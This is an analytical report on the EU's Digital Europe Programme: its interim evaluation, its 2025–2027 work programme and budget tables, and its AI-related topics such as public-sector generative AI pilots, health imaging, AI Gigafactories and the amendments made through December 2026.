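The Commission sent its interim evaluation of Digital Europe to the Council on 18 December 2025. The evaluation consists of a short report, *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), and a longer staff document, *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025). A supporting study by the consultancy Technopolis Group, *Interim evaluation of Digital Europe Programme* (2026), assessed the programme on five criteria: effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence and the value of acting at EU level.

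CEPIS, a European association of informatics societies, reports in its summary, *DIGITAL Shows Strong Results In Driving Europe's Digital Transformation*, that the evaluation was favourable and confirmed the programme's strategic role in carrying out EU digital laws, including the AI Act. The summary also reports an investment of more than EUR 194 million in cybersecurity centres between 2021 and 2024.

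The criticisms mostly concern access to funding. Too few organisations in some member states know about the programme, and applicants struggle with its administrative procedures and with combining its funding with other sources. CEPIS adds that the Commission is working on these problems and has used the findings to design the European Competitiveness Fund, the programme's proposed successor after 2027.

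The Commission department that runs much of the programme also conducted the evaluation, so the European Court of Auditors' more critical 2024 report is a useful check on it. The larger limitation for AI is that the evaluation covers the period up to the end of 2024, when EuroHPC had just chosen the first seven AI Factories and OpenEuroLLM had not yet started. That was too early to judge whether the programme's turn to generative AI had worked.

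## The 2025–2027 work programme: Apply AI, AI Factories and two amendments

The Commission adopted the third main work programme on 28 March 2025, as decision C(2025) 1839, with EUR 1,305.9 million for three years. It is the last under the current EU budget, and the Commission designed it mainly to finish and sustain projects from the earlier programmes. The Commission has amended it three times, in October 2025, March 2026 and December 2026.

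More than half of the original budget is in a chapter called "AI Continent". The table lists the chapter's contents in EUR million, before and after the first two amendments.

| Part of the chapter | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Digital Innovation Hubs | 273 | 272.2 |
| Data spaces and related support | 131.6 | 129.9 |
| Destination Earth | 128 | 120 |
| Apply AI | 104 | 87.3 |
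| Cloud and edge computing | 69 | 62.9 |
| **Total** | **705.6** | **672.3** |

Most of the chapter's money is for hubs, data, cloud and Destination Earth, which the Commission used to budget for separately, so the chapter's title is a poor guide to AI spending. The Apply AI topics, the closest equivalent of the previous programme's AI strand, received 8% of the new programme's budget. That is about EUR 35 million a year, compared with EUR 65 million a year for the AI strand in 2023–2024.

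Computing received much more, with EUR 820.2 million for EuroHPC over the same three years under its own work programme. The annual amount rises from EUR 201.6 million in 2025 to EUR 330.6 million in 2027. The European Commission assigns EUR 775 million of the total to AI Factories, quantum computers and national supercomputing competence centres together. It does not give a figure for each, but a fifth of that sum would exceed the entire Apply AI budget.

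### The Apply AI topics

In October 2025, the Commission published the Apply AI Strategy, its plan for spreading AI in key sectors and the public sector. It had budgeted for the strategy's implementation about six months earlier, so the work programme's topics reflect earlier priorities, especially GenAI4EU and the health projects of the previous programme.

| Topic | March 2025 (EUR million) | March 2026 (EUR million) | Calls, as of March 2026 |
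|---|---|---|---|
| Testing facilities | 26 | 16 | 2027 |
| Generative AI in public administrations | 23 | 22.8 | 2025 and 2026 |
| Virtual worlds test beds | 20 | 17 | 2026 |
| AI in medical imaging | 16 | 14.4 | 2026 |
| AI-based image screening | 10 | 9 | 2026 |
| Virtual human twins | 9 | 8.1 | 2027 |
| **Total** | **104** | **87.3** | |

#### Generative AI in public administrations

The Commission offered EUR 21 million for three or four pilot projects, each with EUR 5–7 million of EU money. National, regional and local administrations apply in groups, and universities or civil society organisations can join to support them. The Commission suggested four broad uses:

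- analysing options for urban planning, infrastructure and transport
- improving internal work, such as budgeting and staff allocation
- chatbots and agents that guide people through several public services in one place
- making laws readable by machines and complicated procedures easier for people to understand

The grant pays the administrations to buy AI rather than paying AI companies to develop it. They can use the money to have a supplier fine-tune a foundation model, build an application on it and connect the application to existing systems. They can also buy computing infrastructure, maintenance and help with staff skills. To avoid a conflict of interest, the Commission bars members of a winning consortium from bidding for the consortium's contracts.

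Applicants must attach a letter in which their national, regional or local authorities promise to pay the other half of the costs. This favours administrations that already have money and political support for a project. It also gives the pilots a better chance of lasting, since authorities that abandon them would lose their own investment.

The Commission requires solutions that use models from European companies or laboratories. It wants the pilots to create demand for European AI as well as improve public services. These aims can conflict, because an administration cannot use a non-European model even if it would do the job better. Work on OpenEuroLLM, the open-source model that Digital Europe funds, had started only seven months before most of the 2025 calls closed, so applicants needed European models that were more developed.

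A separate project is to help other administrations copy the successful pilots. It will document the software, organise training and set up a community of practice. The cuts reduced its budget from EUR 2 million to EUR 1.8 million.

#### Health

The medical imaging topic will fund one project for 48 months. The project is to extend Cancer Image Europe, the platform that the first work programme funded to connect collections of cancer images, to other diseases and introduce AI tools in hospitals. These tools must combine at least one type of scan with another type of data, such as laboratory results or genetic data. A doctor could use the combined data to predict how a patient's disease will develop, which an image alone may not show.

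The Commission names four obstacles to using these tools: poor data quality, high costs, too little clinical evidence and too little training for health workers. The project therefore has to evaluate the tools in practice and train staff. It also has to make the platform work with the European Health Data Space, the EU's system for sharing health data.

The image screening topic is for medical centres that have scanners but few specialists. It will fund up to two pilots of a cloud-based system that works as follows:

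1. The centre scans a patient in the course of normal care.
2. The AI system looks for possible abnormalities, including ones unrelated to the reason for the scan.
3. If it detects one, it sends the patient's data and the suspected finding to a doctor with the right expertise, who may work elsewhere.
4. The doctor confirms or rejects the finding and plans the next steps.

The system also helps the centre decide which cases are most urgent. The design is fairly cautious, because a qualified doctor has to check the AI's findings. But if the system produces too many false alarms, reviewing them could worsen the staff shortage it is meant to relieve.

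The pilots must analyse cost-efficiency and prepare a plan for regulatory approval. Digital Europe pays only for this trial stage, and the Commission expects national, regional or private funding for wider use. The Commission points the pilots to the medical imaging topic for suitable algorithms, but both calls are in 2026 and the imaging project lasts a year longer. The pilots may therefore have to start with algorithms from elsewhere, which the rules allow.

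The virtual human twins topic builds on the previous programme's platform for computer models of organs and diseases. It adds a nine-month contract for independent testing of the platform, and an incubator that introduces developers to hospitals, advises them on regulation and helps them find funding.

#### Virtual worlds

The Commission plans two networks of test beds for virtual and extended reality, one for industry and one for uses such as education, culture and health care. Each must have sites in at least three countries and offer developers headsets, computing power, technical advice and access to test users. The test beds account for almost a fifth of the Apply AI budget, but counting all of that as AI spending overstates the amount, because they will combine AI with other technologies such as sensors, digital twins and cloud computing.

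### The hubs' new AI focus

The innovation hubs have the largest budget in the chapter. In 2025 the Commission offered EUR 170 million to continue the existing network, more than half the money in the year's first set of calls. It planned another EUR 80 million for 2026. Only hubs that were already in the network or had earned a Seal of Excellence could apply. At the time, Digital Europe was funding 151 hubs, and 76 more that had the Seal were funded from national or regional budgets.

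In the new phase, each hub must provide a first-line AI help desk that offers businesses and public bodies support, including basic information on the AI Act. The hub must also know what the AI Factories, testing facilities and AI-on-demand platform offer, and refer clients to them. For example, a small manufacturer that wants to adapt a language model could ask its local hub for training and for help getting time on a EuroHPC supercomputer.

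This division of labour makes sense because most small firms have probably never heard of EuroHPC. But most hubs already offered AI services before the new phase began, so the change is partly in emphasis.

The Commission also wants the hubs to use AI products from European start-ups, small firms and EU projects where possible. Its AI Office has invited suppliers to present their products to the network, according to the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for European AI providers*. The tool that best suits a hub's client may not be European, but the words "where possible" leave hubs some room to give neutral advice.

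The hubs must now count their referrals to AI facilities and report separately on their AI services. They also give clients a questionnaire on digital maturity before and after helping them. The results are better evidence than a count of hubs with AI competences, but the Commission cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to the hub without a comparison group, because clients that seek out a hub might have modernised anyway.

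### Data for the AI Factories

The Commission now presents the data spaces as a source of training data for AI Factories. It groups them with cloud computing under the heading "Data Spaces and Cloud for the AI Factories", which had a budget of EUR 200.6 million in the original programme. Its reasoning is that a start-up with access to a supercomputer still needs data, and that the data spaces should hold well-organised data from many sectors.

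Most of the projects continue earlier work, including data spaces for tourism, skills, manufacturing, genomics and cultural heritage. The Commission added the same request to the tourism and cultural heritage topics for links with AI Factories, so that developers can train models on the data, but gave no separate budget for those links. Other projects under the heading, such as a EUR 18 million topic on helping companies report data to regulators, have little to do with training AI.

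Companies may also be reluctant to give valuable data to AI developers. The European Commission suggests rewarding them with a share of the profits, exclusive access to AI results or joint ownership of the products, but leaves the data spaces and AI Factories to work out the arrangements. This may be difficult, because it is hard to measure how much one company's data contributed to a model trained on data from hundreds.

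Simpl, the open-source software for connecting clouds and data spaces, is the largest cloud project, with EUR 52.9 million after the cuts. It already supports 11 data spaces, and the Commission wants to use it to connect AI Factories with supercomputing resources.

A EUR 9 million contract will make EU translation archives, conference transcripts and audiovisual material available through ALT-EDIC, the language consortium. This material is useful for training AI because human translators have already matched the same text in many languages. The contract also covers member states' national languages that are not official EU languages.

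Destination Earth is another source of data. The Commission wants its foundation model for weather and climate to be open to companies, which could adapt it for farming, energy or health. The model must also show how uncertain its predictions are, which matters for a town deciding whether to pay for flood defences.

### The October 2025 amendment

On 6 October 2025 the Commission changed the programme to pay for newer priorities. The main one was AI Gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *Digital Europe Programme amended to accelerate the Commission’s digital ambitions* (2025). The amendment also added money for digital identity wallets, innovation hubs in associated countries, centres that fight disinformation, a European alliance on self-driving cars and an investment platform for affordable housing.

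To make room, the Commission reduced several budgets and cancelled two strands of work. It does not name them in its consolidated text. The most likely candidates are two items that disappeared from the 2026 calls: EUR 16 million to add generative AI to the existing testing facilities, and EUR 7 million for digital skills academies.

The Apply AI topics took the largest cuts. By March 2026 the "AI Continent" chapter had lost EUR 33.3 million, half of it from Apply AI, whose budget fell by 16%. The hubs lost only 0.3%. Within Apply AI, the health topics generally lost a tenth of their money and the virtual worlds test beds lost 15%. The public administration pilots kept their EUR 21 million because that call had already closed.

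The Commission cut the topics meant to carry out the Apply AI Strategy in the same month that it published the strategy. The money stayed in AI because it went to the Gigafactories, but these serve developers of very large models. The cancelled upgrade would have helped companies test generative AI in factories, hospitals, farms and cities.

### AI Gigafactories

An AI Gigafactory is a planned computing site, much larger than an AI Factory, for training the most advanced AI models. Private investors are to provide much of the money. The EU's InvestAI initiative includes a planned European fund of EUR 20 billion for the sites.

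The Commission's announcement of the October amendment does not state how much the main programme contributes. The budget tables do not make the amount clear either, because the amended programme keeps the old total of EUR 1,305.9 million despite cuts to many of its parts.

On 22 October 2025, the cybersecurity centre announced that it had moved EUR 35 million from its own Digital Europe budget to the Gigafactories (ECCC, 2025). This was nearly a tenth of its budget for 2025–2027, but less than 0.2% of the planned EUR 20 billion fund.

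EuroHPC also needed a wider legal mandate because its founding regulation covered AI Factories but not Gigafactories. The Commission proposed the change on 15 July 2025. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) is the draft that officials prepared for ministers to discuss on 8–9 December.

TelcoTitans' *EC's AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reported that the Commission had delayed the call for Gigafactory sites, which it had aimed to open by the end of 2025. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, agreed to help speed up the funding and development of the sites. The delay makes the October trade-off look worse, because the Commission had taken money from smaller projects with calls planned for 2026.

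### The March 2026 amendment

On 19 March 2026 the Commission replaced the testing topic. Under the original version, up to four existing facilities would each have received up to EUR 4 million to add generative AI, and EUR 10 million would have funded at least one new facility to test generative AI in another strategic sector. The Commission now plans a single new facility, the Apply AI TEF, with EUR 16 million and a call in 2027.

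The new testing facility covers all kinds of AI and is for sectors outside the four that already have one. It is also meant to support the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. In the amendment, the Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for member states to set these up. A sandbox can send a company to a testing facility, but until now companies outside the four sectors had no suitable one. The new facility must cooperate with the national sandboxes and, as far as possible, lend them its infrastructure when they lack equipment.

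The new facility fills a gap, but it comes late. Under the amendment's timetable, the sandboxes would open months before the Commission invited applications to run the facility. The budget is also small for the task. In 2021 the Commission gave the manufacturing facility EUR 30 million to serve one sector for five years, whereas the new facility has about half as much to serve many sectors for two to three years.

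The Commission also tightened the security rules by applying the conditions of Article 12(6) to the organisations that will run the facility. Companies that want to test their products there must still have their headquarters in the EU or an associated country, as in the 2025 version.

The Commission also made smaller changes. It devoted the EUR 7.8 million skills call of 2026 to AI in health care, with courses for doctors, data scientists and software developers. The winner must work with a planned European network of AI-powered screening centres, one of the main projects in the Apply AI Strategy. For several topics, including the virtual human twins incubator, the Commission switched to lump-sum grants, which pay a fixed amount for completed work instead of reimbursing actual costs. This reduces paperwork, one of the applicants' main complaints in the interim evaluation.

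### December 2026 and the end of the programme

The Commission adopted a third amendment on 4 December 2026, as decision C(2026) 8665. For AI, it supports a European, fully open-source software stack, according to the European Commission's *Digital Europe Programme amended to support the deployment of innovative digital capacities*. A software stack is the set of programs developers need to build and run AI models. The EU already funds supercomputers and an open-source model, and a European stack would make developers less dependent on foreign software to build models and run them on those computers. The announcement gives no budget for the stack.

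The same amendment adds actions on cybersecurity, defence against drones, age verification and digital identity. Counter-drone technology has military uses, so it is a likely candidate for the stricter exclusion of foreign-controlled firms that the EU extended to dual-use technology in December 2025.

The software stack has one budget year left, 2027. The Parliament and the member states will decide whether the programme's proposed successor, the European Competitiveness Fund, starts in 2028 and how much of it goes to AI.

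Much of the work will continue after Digital Europe ends. The 2027 calls include a four-year incubator and a testing facility that could run for three years, and Destination Earth is not due to complete its full digital model of the planet until 2030. If the testing facilities and hubs cannot find enough paying customers before their grants end, they will need money from the new fund or from national governments.
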